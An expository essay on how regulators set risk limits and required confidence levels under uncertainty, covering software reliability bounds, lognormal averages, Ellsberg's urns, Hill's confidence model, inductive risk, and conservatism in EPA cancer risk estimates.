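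Someone who is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands seldom thinks that it will fail every time if she is wrong. If she is certain that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100, the bound on her average risk falls from about 1 in 99 to 1 in 5,000. To guarantee an average of 1 in 1,000, she would then need only about 91% confidence in 1 in 10,000, instead of the 99.91% she would need without that limit. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this option but warn that it is harder to defend, because it replaces an assumption that can't be too optimistic with a second claim that the expert has to be certain of.

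The worst case also underrates good systems, because it assumes that every acceptable system is only just acceptable. In the table above, the bound can never fall below 0.0005, even after a million clean tests. Bishop and colleagues think most experts would find this unreasonable. They show that this lower limit disappears if the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults. If she gives that a probability of 50%, and is still 99% confident that the probability of failure is at most 0.0005, 1,000 clean tests bring the bound down to 0.00019.

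Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) explain in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* that perfection could be easier to believe in than a very low failure rate, because the two claims rest on different evidence. An engineer can argue that a program is simple enough for its designers to have got it completely right. To argue that a program has faults but will fail only once in a billion demands, she has to know how rarely those faults cause a failure.

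Zhao and colleagues also describe a design in which doubt is multiplied by the risk instead of added to it. A complex main system has a very simple backup, and the pair fails only if both do. Suppose the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect. Even if an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does, the pair's average failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000. For the backup alone, the 1% doubt would rule out claiming a failure probability below 1 in 100. The multiplication is valid only if the main system's failure on a given demand is independent of whether the backup is perfect.

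*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) treats the few probabilities an assessor was willing to state as her real beliefs. The worst-case distribution, which no one is expected to believe, is only the most pessimistic way to fill in the rest. As she states more probabilities, the bound approaches the answer that her full beliefs would give.

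They add that no single spread is the worst for every question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns that using the worst case for one question to answer another leads to unjustified optimism. In the example of the 50 clean tests above, the spread that makes the average risk highest puts the 1% doubt at a failure rate of 1 in 50. A system that bad would probably have failed at least once in 50 tests, so under this spread the expert's confidence in 0.0005 rises from 99% to 99.6%. But if the doubt belongs just above 0.0005, the tests do little to distinguish good systems from bad ones, and her confidence stays at 99%. A regulator who wants cautious figures for both average risk and confidence has to calculate each separately.

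### Why errors in the two directions don't cancel

Even an expert who can describe her full beliefs may find that her average risk is much higher than her best guess. Suppose she thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Her best guess might be 1 in 1,000, which is a factor of ten from each, but the average is about 1 in 200 because the higher rate raises the average far more than the lower rate lowers it.

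Risk analysts often describe beliefs like this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure rate follows a bell curve. Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert whose most likely failure rate is 0.003, near the middle of the IEC 61508 safety band that runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If her distribution is wide enough, her average failure rate is 0.01, on the edge of the next, less demanding band. She is then only 67% confident that the system belongs in the intended band or a better one, slightly below the 70% confidence that the standard requires for some hardware data.

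To see whether experts have such lopsided beliefs, Bloomfield and colleagues gave 12 of them a case study of a nuclear safety function. The experts judged it four times: after a 20-minute presentation, after individually asking for more information, after seeing everyone's additional information, and after a group discussion. Three were doubters who gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it met the limit of 1 in 100, yet their average estimate was exactly at that limit. The experiment was small and could not show which group was right. Bloomfield and colleagues used it only to make the lopsided curve more plausible.

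A best guess can also be misleading if nobody says what kind of guess it is. For a lognormal distribution with parameters μ and σ, where σ measures the spread, Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, give these formulas:

- most likely value = exp(μ − σ²)
- median = exp(μ)
- average = exp(μ + σ²/2)
- 95th percentile = exp(μ + 1.645σ)

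In an example from Britton and colleagues, a contractor reports 50 failures per million hours, and an analyst adds a spread in which the 95th percentile is nine times the median. If the 50 was the median, the average is 122. If it was the most likely value, the average is 727. If it was the average, the average stays at 50 and the spread only lowers the median to about 20. Britton and colleagues write that aerospace analysts typically assume the reported figure is the average, often without a strong reason. They recommend treating it as the median.

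### When the average is higher than the 95th percentile

When estimates of a risk vary widely enough, their average depends mostly on the few experts or models that give the highest estimates. The US Department of Energy (DOE) faced this problem with two studies of earthquake hazards at its sites, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one by the Electric Power Research Institute. In DOE's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), a standard since cancelled, a working group advised against relying on the average from either study. The Livermore average generally lay above the 85th percentile, and DOE doubted that estimates that high were realistic. DOE noted that a single expert's model of ground motion could dominate the top of the range.

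DOE also compared the 85th percentile with the median for one strength of shaking. The ratio was about 3.5 in the EPRI study. In the Livermore study it was 7.2 without the disputed expert and 11.2 with him or her. If these spreads were lognormal, the averages would lie roughly where the table shows:

| Spread | σ | Average divided by median | Percentile of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and colleagues' example | 0.9 | 1.5 | 67th |
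| EPRI | 1.2 | 2.1 | 73rd |
| Livermore, without the disputed expert | 1.9 | 6 | 83rd |
| Livermore, with the disputed expert | 2.3 | 15 | 88th |
| Average equal to the 95th percentile | 3.29 | 224 | 95th |

The last row follows from the formulas above. The average exceeds the 95th percentile when σ²/2 is greater than 1.645σ, or when σ is above about 3.29. A system can then satisfy a rule that requires 95% confidence that its risk is below a limit, even though its average risk is over that limit.

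For example, suppose a regulator allows one accident per million years. An analyst's median estimate for a plant is one accident per 400 million years, with a σ of 3.5. Her 95th percentile is about 0.8 accidents per million years, so the plant passes a rule that requires 95% confidence. Her average is about 1.1 per million years, so it fails a rule that applies the same limit to the average. The worst 5% of possibilities, which the 95% rule ignores, account for most of that average.

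A σ of 3.29 is far larger than any in DOE's comparison, but experts tend to understate their uncertainty. Britton and colleagues warn that when analysts ask for the 5th and 95th percentiles, experts are likely to give figures closer to the 25th and 75th. Suppose an expert puts her 95th percentile at nine times the median, but that figure is really her 75th. Her stated σ is about 1.3, and her true σ is almost 3.3. If the lognormal shape still holds that far out, her average risk is about 200 times the median, compared with 2.4 times under her stated σ.

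## If the average risk decides, why set two parameters?

An assessor who has calculated the average risk has already allowed for her doubts about the failure rate. A regulator who also asks how confident she is that the rate is below a limit seems to count the same doubts twice. On this view, the regulator should limit the average risk and drop the confidence requirement.

The argument comes from expected loss. Suppose every failure costs the same amount, *L*, and losses simply add up. If the failure rate *p* is uncertain, the expected loss over *n* uses is

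*n* × *L* × E(*p*)

where E(*p*) is the average risk. Nothing else about the assessor's beliefs appears in the formula, so two systems with the same average risk have the same expected loss, however unsure she is about either of them.

For example, suppose we know for certain that system A fails once in 1,000 uses. System B has a 99% chance of being flawless and a 1% chance of having a fault that makes it fail once in ten uses. B's average risk is 1% of 1 in 10, which is 1 in 1,000, the same as A's. Someone who will use one of them once, and cares only about whether it fails, has no reason to prefer either. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) says the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty "may be moot" for a single event.

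*Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) questions whether second-order probabilities are a separate kind of probability. For B, an assessor can list every combination of the system's condition and its performance on the next use: flawless and works (99%), faulty and works (0.9%), or faulty and fails (0.1%). The chance of failure is 0.1%, and the chance that B is faulty is 1%, the sum of the last two entries. Since both figures come from the same list, the paper finds "no conceptual advantage" in calling one first-order and the other second-order.

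Requiring a level of confidence can also do harm, as when the water authority paid double for a higher average risk. Under a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 99.9% confidence, A meets the limit and B does not, although their expected losses are equal. B would still not meet it if engineers reduced the failure rate of a faulty version to 1 in 100 uses, even though B's average risk would then be a tenth of A's.

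### Failures that come together

This argument is valid, but it covers only a single decision with losses that add up. Over 1,000 uses, A and the original B have the same expected number of failures but reach it in very different ways:

| Over 1,000 uses | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of more than ten failures | about 1 in 100 million | 1% |
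| Expected failures if the system is faulty | – | 100 |

Suppose a region's hospitals can treat the casualties of ten failures but not of eleven. A will almost certainly never overwhelm them, while B has a 1% chance of doing so, so A is better. But if the first failure does all the damage, such as a leak that closes a fishery for good, B is better because it has a 1% chance of causing any leak, compared with 63% for A. Second-order uncertainty can therefore count for or against a system, depending on how losses accumulate. A rule that requires 99.9% confidence selects A in both cases, even though B is better for the fishery.

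Failures cluster only if the systems share the same possible fault. When a company sells 1,000 copies of B that all run the same software, either all of them are faulty or none are. But if 1,000 companies each build their own version, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault, about ten versions will be faulty. Using each version once then carries a 63% chance of at least one failure, the same as using A 1,000 times.

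An assessor can describe all this without mentioning second-order uncertainty. *It's all in your head* (2026) defends the view that one kind of probability, a personal degree of belief, covers uncertainty whatever its source. It relies on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which shows that when the order of a series of results carries no information, someone's beliefs about the series are equivalent to a spread of beliefs about a fixed but unknown rate. That spread affects the assessor's predictions about more than one use. She gives two failures in a row a probability of one in a million for A and one in 10,000 for B. So even without a second layer of probability, she needs more than the chance of failure on the next use.

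### Harm that nobody can undo

The doubt about B matters less if the operator can withdraw it after its first failure. A flawless system never fails, so one failure proves that B is faulty, and a faulty B takes ten uses on average to fail. Withdrawing B at that point reduces the expected number of failures over 1,000 uses from 1 to 0.01. Withdrawing A after its first failure would reduce the expected number only to about 0.63, and the operator would lose the system without having learned anything new about it.

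Withdrawal works only if the harm is seen soon enough to stop it. If B were a food additive whose effects took years to appear, people might complete all 1,000 uses, about 100 of them harmful, before anyone knew it was faulty. The average risk per use would be the same as before, but the evidence would come too late for the operator to act on it. If even one failure would be intolerable, the only useful evidence comes from trials in which a failure does no harm.

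### Finding out first

Fifty trial uses would expose a faulty B about 99.5% of the time, because it would have only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of passing them all. If B passes them all, its average risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 190,000. Fifty trials of A would leave its risk at 1 in 1,000.

To see what the trials are worth, suppose each use earns $900 and each failure costs $1 million. The expected cost of failure is $1,000 per use for either system, so someone who had to decide immediately would use neither. Now suppose the operator can test B first and then run it 1,000 times if it passes:

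1. If B is flawless (99%), it passes and earns $900,000.
2. If B is faulty and the trials expose it (about 0.995%), the operator doesn't use it and loses nothing.
3. If B is faulty but passes (about 0.005%), the expected loss is $99.1 million.

Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities gives an expected gain of about $886,000, which is the most the operator should pay for the trials. Trials of A are worth nothing. A regulator who looked only at average risk would reject both systems and miss the expected gain from testing the other system.

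*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) recommends this approach more generally. Because decision-makers can't reduce aleatory uncertainty, analysts should often average over it first, then ask which gaps in knowledge could change the decision. Its example is uncertainty about the water level a levee can withstand.

For complicated systems, analysts can do this by simulation. Alhussain and Oakley (2017), in *Eliciting judgements about uncertain population means and variances*, describe a two-level method. The computer draws one possible state of the world from an expert's beliefs, simulates many random outcomes in that state, and repeats. For B, about 99 out of 100 draws would show no failures and one would show about 100 failures per 1,000 uses. If the results differ greatly between draws, the decision-maker may want to study the question further.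 One application they mention is the contamination of farm-pasteurised milk with *E. coli*. Faecal contamination of the tank varies between milkings, and the analysts had only expert judgement about how much it varied.

All of this is consistent with expected-loss reasoning, which can account for later decisions and for losses that grow faster than the number of failures. An agency that could calculate these effects wouldn't need a required confidence. Most agencies can't, and a required confidence is a rough substitute for the calculation. Under the rule of 1 in 1,000 at 99.9%, B's developer has to run 22 clean trials, even if nobody has calculated what they are worth. But the rule would require the same 22 trials if each one cost $1 million, far more than the information is worth.

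### Bets with unknown odds

A more radical reply to the objection is that unknown odds matter even for a single use. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two hypothetical urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mixture. A person bets on a colour and wins $100 if they draw it.

Most people Ellsberg asked didn't mind which colour they bet on, but with either colour they preferred to draw from the urn with known odds. No set of probabilities fits these choices. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red is less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same about black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

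In a second example, a single urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. The second pair of bets adds the same prize for yellow to both bets in the first pair, yet the preference reverses. This violates the sure-thing principle, one of the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice, which holds that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on cases in which both give the same result.

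When Ellsberg asked people to reconsider their choices in light of the axioms, many, including Savage himself, kept them, while others followed the axioms. Ellsberg gathered these responses informally. He suggested that people were reacting to ambiguity, by which he meant the amount, reliability and consistency of their information. The economist Frank Knight had earlier distinguished forming an estimate from deciding how much that estimate is worth. A regulator who sets a required confidence as well as a risk limit makes a similar distinction.

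### Preparing for the worst credible probability

Ellsberg's choices show that people dislike unknown odds, but they don't amount to a rule for making decisions. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989, provide one. Someone with too little information to settle on one set of probabilities considers a whole collection of them, *C*. She then values each option *f* by its expected utility under the least favourable member:

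value of *f* = min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)]

If every mixture of red and black balls is credible in the unknown urn, the worst case for a bet on either color is that the urn has no balls of that color. Both bets are therefore worth nothing under this rule, while a bet on the known urn gives a 50% chance of winning $100.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they followed the rule. Under one axiom, uncertainty aversion, someone who is indifferent between two bets likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, tossing a fair coin to choose between betting on red and betting on black gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the unknown urn contains. A second axiom weakens the sure-thing principle. It requires preferences to stay the same when both options are mixed with the same constant option, but not when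 they are mixed with another uncertain bet.

For systems A and B, the rule makes a difference only if the assessor is unsure of the 1% figure. If she accepts exactly 1%, both systems have a risk of 1 in 1,000 on a single use. If she thinks the chance of a fault could be anything up to 5%, she judges B by its worst credible average risk, 1 in 200, and prefers A. A regulator who adopted the rule would have to decide which probabilities were credible enough to include, and that decision would largely serve as a standard of proof.

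### Refusing free information

Critics reply that someone who makes Ellsberg's choices gets into trouble when new information arrives. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, show this with an urn like Ellsberg's. With his colours and a $100 prize, someone who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, and counts every mixture as credible, would reason as follows:

1. A bet on black or yellow wins with a probability of two-thirds, so it is worth about $67. A bet on red or yellow might win only one-third of the time, so it is worth about $33. She plans to bet on black or yellow.
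2. Someone offers to tell her, before she bets, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins with either bet.
3. If it isn't, the chance of red is now between one-third and 100%, and the chance of black is between zero and two-thirds. The worst case for red is better, so she would switch to red.
4. If she accepts the information, she therefore ends up with the bet on red or yellow, which she values at only $33. She would pay up to $33 not to be told.

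If she doesn't foresee the switch, she may pay a small fee to choose later and end up with a bet she could have had for nothing. She could instead resolve to stick to her plan, but that has odd results too. Suppose she can first pay a fee for a $100 prize if the ball is yellow, and then bets only after learning that it isn't. She pays if the fee is below about $33 and later bets on black, but if the fee is higher, she doesn't pay and later bets on red. The two situations differ only in money she has already spent or kept. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that a rational person would be embarrassed by such behaviour and would give up Ellsberg's choices.

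Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, answers that a person who turns down information is protecting a plan she knows she would otherwise abandon, and isn't averse to information itself. If she could commit in advance to a bet for each possible piece of news, the news could never make her worse off, because she could always commit to ignoring it. He accepts that choosing a bet that is worse in every case is irrational, but not that everyone must feel embarrassed by the other behavior at issue.

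Siniscalchi's title refers to a choice among three things a theory might offer: full freedom in how people respond to ambiguity, sticking to plans, and ignoring the past and whatever can no longer happen. Savage's theory offers the last two but excludes Ellsberg's choices. Siniscalchi shares some of the critics' unease about theories in which the past matters. The dispute is partly about which of the three a rational person should give up, which can't be settled by looking at how people choose between Ellsberg's urns.

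### Figures that someone else has to check

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices because they misapply a sensible habit. In everyday life, a person who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it, so it is rational to be wary. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard the same wariness as a mistake in an experiment where nobody can change the odds. But a regulator is often in the everyday position, because the developer usually knows more about the system and chooses which evidence to present. Even critics of Ellsberg's choices therefore have a reason to want more than a favourable average.

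A developer who reports only an average can manipulate it by changing a hidden assumption. If the chance that B is faulty is really 5%, its average risk is 1 in 200, but a developer who assumes 1% can report 1 in 1,000. Kutej and Rass warn that single probability estimates often hide both the range of possibilities and the assumptions behind them, which makes an assessment harder to trace.

The average can also be impossible to confirm by testing. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) points out that a probability averaged over an analyst's ignorance describes how she would bet, not how the system behaves. An auditor who ran A a million times should see about 1,000 failures, which would confirm its average. If she ran B a million times, she would see either no failures or about 100,000. To check B's average, she needs to know both the chance of a fault and the failure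 rate of a faulty system.

Requiring a confidence figure doesn't remove the incentive to distort the numbers, because a developer can meet that requirement by understating the chance of a fault. It can also be hard to tell whether an assessor reports her confidence honestly. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that nobody observes the true probabilities, only outcomes, so no scoring method based on outcomes can guarantee honest reports of second-order uncertainty. If an auditor could use each system only once, she couldn't distinguish an assessor who thinks the system is like A from one who thinks it is like B, because both predict a 0.1% chance of failure. Repeated trials of the same system would help, as would a record of how often similar systems turned out to be faulty. The record would have to be long, because if 5% of systems are faulty, an auditor who examines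 20 has a 36% chance of finding no faulty ones.

Chowdhary and Dupuis (2018), in *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification*, propose that before anyone collects test data, the interested parties agree on a best-guess model, on how far the truth might differ from it, and on a performance standard that must hold across that whole range. The method quantifies the difference with relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution departs from another, and holds fixed any distribution that is already known.

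For B, the best guess is a 1% chance of a fault, and a relative entropy of up to about 0.041 allows any chance from zero to 5%. B's highest average risk is then 1 in 200, while A's stays at 1 in 1,000. If the regulator also commits in advance to a decision for each possible test result, it binds itself in a way that the person in Siniscalchi's example can't. The developer then can't wait for the results and argue for whichever assumption would let the system pass.

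## Should graver harms call for a lower limit, more confidence, or both?

A regulator that commits to a required confidence level before testing still has to choose that level. Most people would want stronger evidence that a reactor's protection system works than that a coffee machine does, because a mistake about the reactor would do far more harm. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

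The philosopher Richard Rudner made the argument in 1953. One of his examples was the hypothesis that a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic contaminant. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, opposes the argument but sets it out in three steps:

1. Evidence and logic don't completely settle whether a hypothesis is true.
2. Anyone who accepts or rejects the hypothesis may therefore be wrong.
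3. Scientists therefore have a moral duty to consider what each kind of mistake would cost when they decide how much evidence is enough.

A simplified version gives a formula for the required confidence. Approving an unacceptable system is a missed hazard, with cost *M*. Rejecting an acceptable one is a false alarm, with cost *F*. If an assessor's confidence that a system is acceptable is *C*, the expected cost of approving it is (1 − *C*)*M* and the expected cost of rejecting it is *CF*. Approving is cheaper when

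*C* > *M* / (*M* + *F*)

If missing a hazard and raising a false alarm are equally bad, an assessor can declare something safe with any confidence above 50% that there is no hazard. If missing a hazard is 99 times as bad, the assessor must be more than 99% confident.

The economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that missing a hazard from a toxic chemical can be catastrophic, while a false alarm only deprives people of the modest benefits of a safe chemical. Adelman explains in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* that Page thought standard statistical tests were unsuited to this problem because they assume the chemical is harmless and limit false alarms rather than missed hazards. For example, if a chemical gives tumours to 1 in 100 animals and nothing else causes them, a study of 50 animals can't raise a false alarm, but it has a 61% chance of finding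 no tumours.

Adelman replies that statistical tests are more flexible than their critics think. An "equivalence test" starts from the assumption that a chemical is harmful, and the data have to show otherwise. The failure-free test for reactor protection systems already works this way, because the tester treats the system as unacceptable until it has handled thousands of demands without failing.

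Page's argument also depends on false alarms doing little harm. MacGillivray points out that unnecessary regulation can use up public money that would have protected people from something else. It may also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to live shorter lives, although the claim that regulation causes deaths in this way is controversial. A regulator therefore has to estimate, in each case, the harm from a false alarm as well as the harm from a missed hazard.

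### Who should weigh the mistakes?

Rudner thought scientists had to weigh the consequences of error themselves, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their job. Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that they should do neither, and should instead report how probable a hypothesis is and let decision-makers apply their own values.

MacGillivray defends a similar division of labour. The consequences of overestimating a flood risk depend on whether a town responds by building a levee, moving its residents or improving its evacuation plan. An assessor who adjusted her estimate to allow for those consequences would need a different estimate for each option. Other people might also reuse her figure in decisions she had never considered, and she has no democratic mandate to decide which mistakes matter most.

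The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that values enter much earlier, when scientists choose a model, interpret unclear data or decide how to weigh conflicting studies. They can't leave those choices to someone else and still produce a probability. MacGillivray answers that scientists can try several models and report how much the results differ. But he accepts that a full analysis is often too expensive, so scientists will still have to make some of the choices themselves.

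Douglas later added that scientists are also uncertain about the probabilities they report, so they must still judge whether a probability is reliable enough to use. MacGillivray replies that second-order uncertainty can be averaged into a single probability, and that assessors can separately report how much they expect new data to change it. That second report is essential because two very different systems can have the same average, as A and B did.

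A dispute over formaldehyde shows how much these choices can matter. Mayo (1988), in *Toward a More Objective Understanding of the Evidence of Carcinogenic Risk*, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reached opposite conclusions from the same data within a few months in 1981. After rats exposed to formaldehyde developed nasal cancers, EPA staff recommended making the chemical a priority for review. The law set a low standard of proof for this step, which would lead to closer scrutiny, not regulation. It required only a possibility that the agency had a reasonable basis for finding a significant risk.

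After the Reagan administration took office, a new EPA official named Todhunter reassessed the evidence. He gave less weight to the rat studies and more to studies of people, which he took to show little or no risk. In September the agency reversed the recommendation. Todhunter said he had kept to the range of risk that agencies usually considered a public concern. If so, the agency had kept the same risk tolerance but in effect raised its standard of proof.

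Mayo accepts that values influenced both assessments, but not that the choice between them was purely political. People who disagree about how much to regulate can still check whether the data support an estimate. For instance, a study too small to detect an increase in cancer can't show that there is no increase.

### Letting the stakes choose the probabilities

The economist Brian Hill has developed a model that accepts Rudner's link between stakes and evidence but keeps the experts out of the value judgement. According to Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, the more is at stake in a decision, the more confidence someone needs in a probability judgement before relying on it. The model works as follows:

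1. Experts give a series of ranges for an unknown probability, each wider than the last. They are more confident in the wider ranges. Hill calls the series a confidence ranking.
2. Policy makers decide how much confidence to require at each level of stakes. Hill calls this their cautiousness coefficient.
3. The stakes of a particular decision then determine which range to use.
4. The decision-maker compares the options using only the probabilities in that range.

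For the last step, Hill's 2013 paper uses Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule of judging each option by its worst credible probability. The paper measures an option's stakes by its worst possible outcome.

Hill gives the example of a component whose probability of failure under extreme conditions is between 2 and 5 in 10,000 at 95% statistical confidence, and between 0.5 and 6.5 in 10,000 at 99%. Suppose a smelter and a nuclear plant could each use this component instead of a more expensive one that never fails. Policy makers require 95% confidence for the smelter and 99% for the plant.

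| | Smelter | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from the cheaper component | $6,000 | $6 million |
| Cost of a failure | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Highest failure probability in the range | 5 in 10,000 | 6.5 in 10,000 |
| Highest expected cost of failure | $5,000 | $6.5 million |
| Decision | Use it | Don't use it |

Every dollar amount in the problem is 1,000 times larger for the plant. Someone who used the same probability for both cases and valued every dollar equally would therefore make the same decision in both. Under Hill's model, the decisions differ because the 95% range isn't reliable enough for the plant. If more data brought the top of the 99% range below 6 in 10,000, the plant could use the component too.

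*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) describes a version in which a person has no definite preference when her confidence is too low for the stakes. She prefers one option only if it is better under every probability in the range. For the nuclear plant, the expected cost of failure ranges from $500,000 to $6.5 million, and the $6 million saving falls within that range, so she can't say which component is better. The default outcome holds until someone finds better evidence.

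Hill (2019) explains in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* how the model separates beliefs from values. Ann and Bob have the same beliefs about an urn of black and white balls, and each is considering a bet with $1 billion at stake. Ann allows for any chance of black from 0% to 100%, while Bob is willing to rely on a range of 25% to 75%. They disagree only about how much confidence such a large bet requires. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's original rule, each person has one range, so if an expert reports a wide range, nobody can tell whether she has little evidence or is cautious.

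IPCC reports already contain something like a confidence ranking, and Hill (2025) uses them as an example in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*. The IPCC has high confidence that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is "likely" (at least 66% probable) to be between 2.5°C and 4°C. It has only medium confidence that the figure is "very likely" (at least 90% probable) to be below 5°C. A planner who accepts medium confidence can therefore assume that the chance of exceeding 5°C is at most 10%. A planner who requires high confidence can use only the first estimate, so she has to allow for a chance of up to 34%.

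A common objection to models like Hill's is the Dutch book argument: if someone's betting odds break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets on which they are certain to lose money. Hill replies that the argument assumes people would buy and sell a bet at the same price, and would accept the same odds whatever the stakes. Suppose someone knows only that an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and 20 white ones. She might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million if a black ball is drawn, and sell it for no less than $800,000. Hill argues that this is reasonable, and shows that people who follow his model don't expose themselves to certain losses.

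Deciding what counts as one decision is harder. Suppose 1,000 smelters apply to use the cheaper component. If the regulator considers each application separately, it requires 95% confidence and approves them all. But together the smelters could lose $10 billion, as much as the nuclear plant could, so a regulator that treats the applications as one decision should require 99% confidence and refuse them all.

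### Counting severity twice

A regulator can respond to a graver harm by lowering the risk limit, raising the required confidence, or both. Suppose each failure of a system becomes ten times more harmful. If the regulator lowers the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a system exactly at the limit does the same expected harm as before. If the regulator also raises the required confidence from 99% to 99.9%, the developer must run about 23,000 more failure-free tests at the new limit.

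Whether those extra tests are justified depends on how bad an unacceptable system might be. Suppose a system will face 1,000 demands and a false alarm costs $1 million. The cost of a missed hazard is the expected harm beyond what the limit allows, and the formula above then gives the required confidence:

| Harm per failure | Risk limit | Failure rate of an unacceptable system | Cost of a missed hazard | Required confidence |
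|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5 times the limit | $4 million | 80% |
| $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 5 times the limit | $4 million | 80% |
| $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | $99 million | 99% |
| $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | $999 million | 99.9% |

In the first two rows, an unacceptable system always fails five times as often as the limit allows. Lowering the limit fully offsets the greater harm, so a regulator who also required more confidence would be counting the severity twice. In the last two rows, an unacceptable system has a serious fault and fails on one demand in ten, however strict the limit is. Missing a hazard is then about ten times as harmful as before, so the regulator has good reason to both lower the limit and require more confidence.

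Raising the required confidence alone wouldn't be enough in either case. A regulator who kept the limit at 1 in 1,000 would still approve a system known with certainty to fail at exactly that rate, even though it would now do ten times as much harm.

Severity can also affect the risk estimate itself. Some people think agencies should estimate cancer risks more cautiously than other risks because cancer is a worse way to die. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue instead, in *The Perils of Prudence*, that if society especially wants to prevent cancer deaths, it should give those deaths more weight when it decides what to do, not exaggerate how likely they are.

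Some people hold that the loss from a disaster rises with the square of the number killed, so that 1,000 deaths at once are as bad as a million separate deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt this, and say that even if it were true, it wouldn't justify inflating the estimate of an accident's probability.

### A required confidence nobody chose

An agency can also set a very high required confidence by accident. Analysts often estimate a cancer risk by multiplying three factors: how much of a chemical is released, how much of it reaches people, and how much cancer each unit of exposure causes. If they are unsure of all three and use the 95th percentile of each for safety, the agency might think it has required 95% confidence in the result, but the real figure is about 99.8%.

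To see why, suppose the three factors are independent and lognormal, each with the same spread σ. The logarithm of the risk is the sum of their logarithms:

1. Each 95th percentile is 1.645σ above the median on the logarithmic scale, so together they are 3 × 1.645σ above it.
2. The spread of the sum is only √3 × σ, because high values of one factor often coincide with low values of another.
3. The estimate is therefore 3 × 1.645 / √3, or about 2.85, standard deviations above the median. This is about the 99.8th percentile.

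The effect grows with the number of factors:

| Factors at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the result | Chance that the true risk is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 99.8th | about 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 99.99th | about 1 in 8,500 |

To get 95% confidence in the product of three such factors, the analysts should set each at about its 83rd percentile. The correction would be smaller if the factors tended to be high together. If they always rose and fell together, three 95th percentiles would give exactly the 95th percentile of the risk.

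### Are official risk estimates too high?

In 1986, Nichols and Zeckhauser described stacked assumptions of this kind at the EPA. The agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. To estimate the highest individual risk, it imagined someone who spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It used results from the most sensitive animals and counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones. These assumptions are conservative, meaning they are chosen to err toward overstating the risk. If analysts multiply five independent factors and set each at twice its expected value, their estimate is 32 times the expected risk.

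Nichols and Zeckhauser were especially concerned that the overstatement varied between hazards. Suppose chemical A is really twice as dangerous as chemical B, but an agency overestimates A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the agency bans B and manufacturers switch to A, its caution will increase the danger.

Something similar could have happened when the EPA reduced the amount of lead in petrol in 1985. Critics feared that refiners would add more benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the concentrations in ordinary air. For lead, it counted only effects documented at or near current exposures, and it left women out of its estimate of heart deaths. This biased the comparison against reducing lead. The reduction went ahead partly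 because benzene's estimated risk was still small, at fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations.

In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, Finkel accepts that uneven caution can distort priorities, but doubts that official estimates are generally too high. In the late 1980s, analysts commonly ignored the chemicals people inhale from hot shower water and assumed that people vary no more in their sensitivity to carcinogens than inbred laboratory rats do. Omissions like these could offset some of the conservative assumptions.

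Finkel also thinks critics confuse how unlikely an estimate is with how far it is from the average. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average radon level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about 20% of homes exceeded it because a few very high readings had raised the average. Similarly, a risk estimate that is probably too high can still be close to the average risk.

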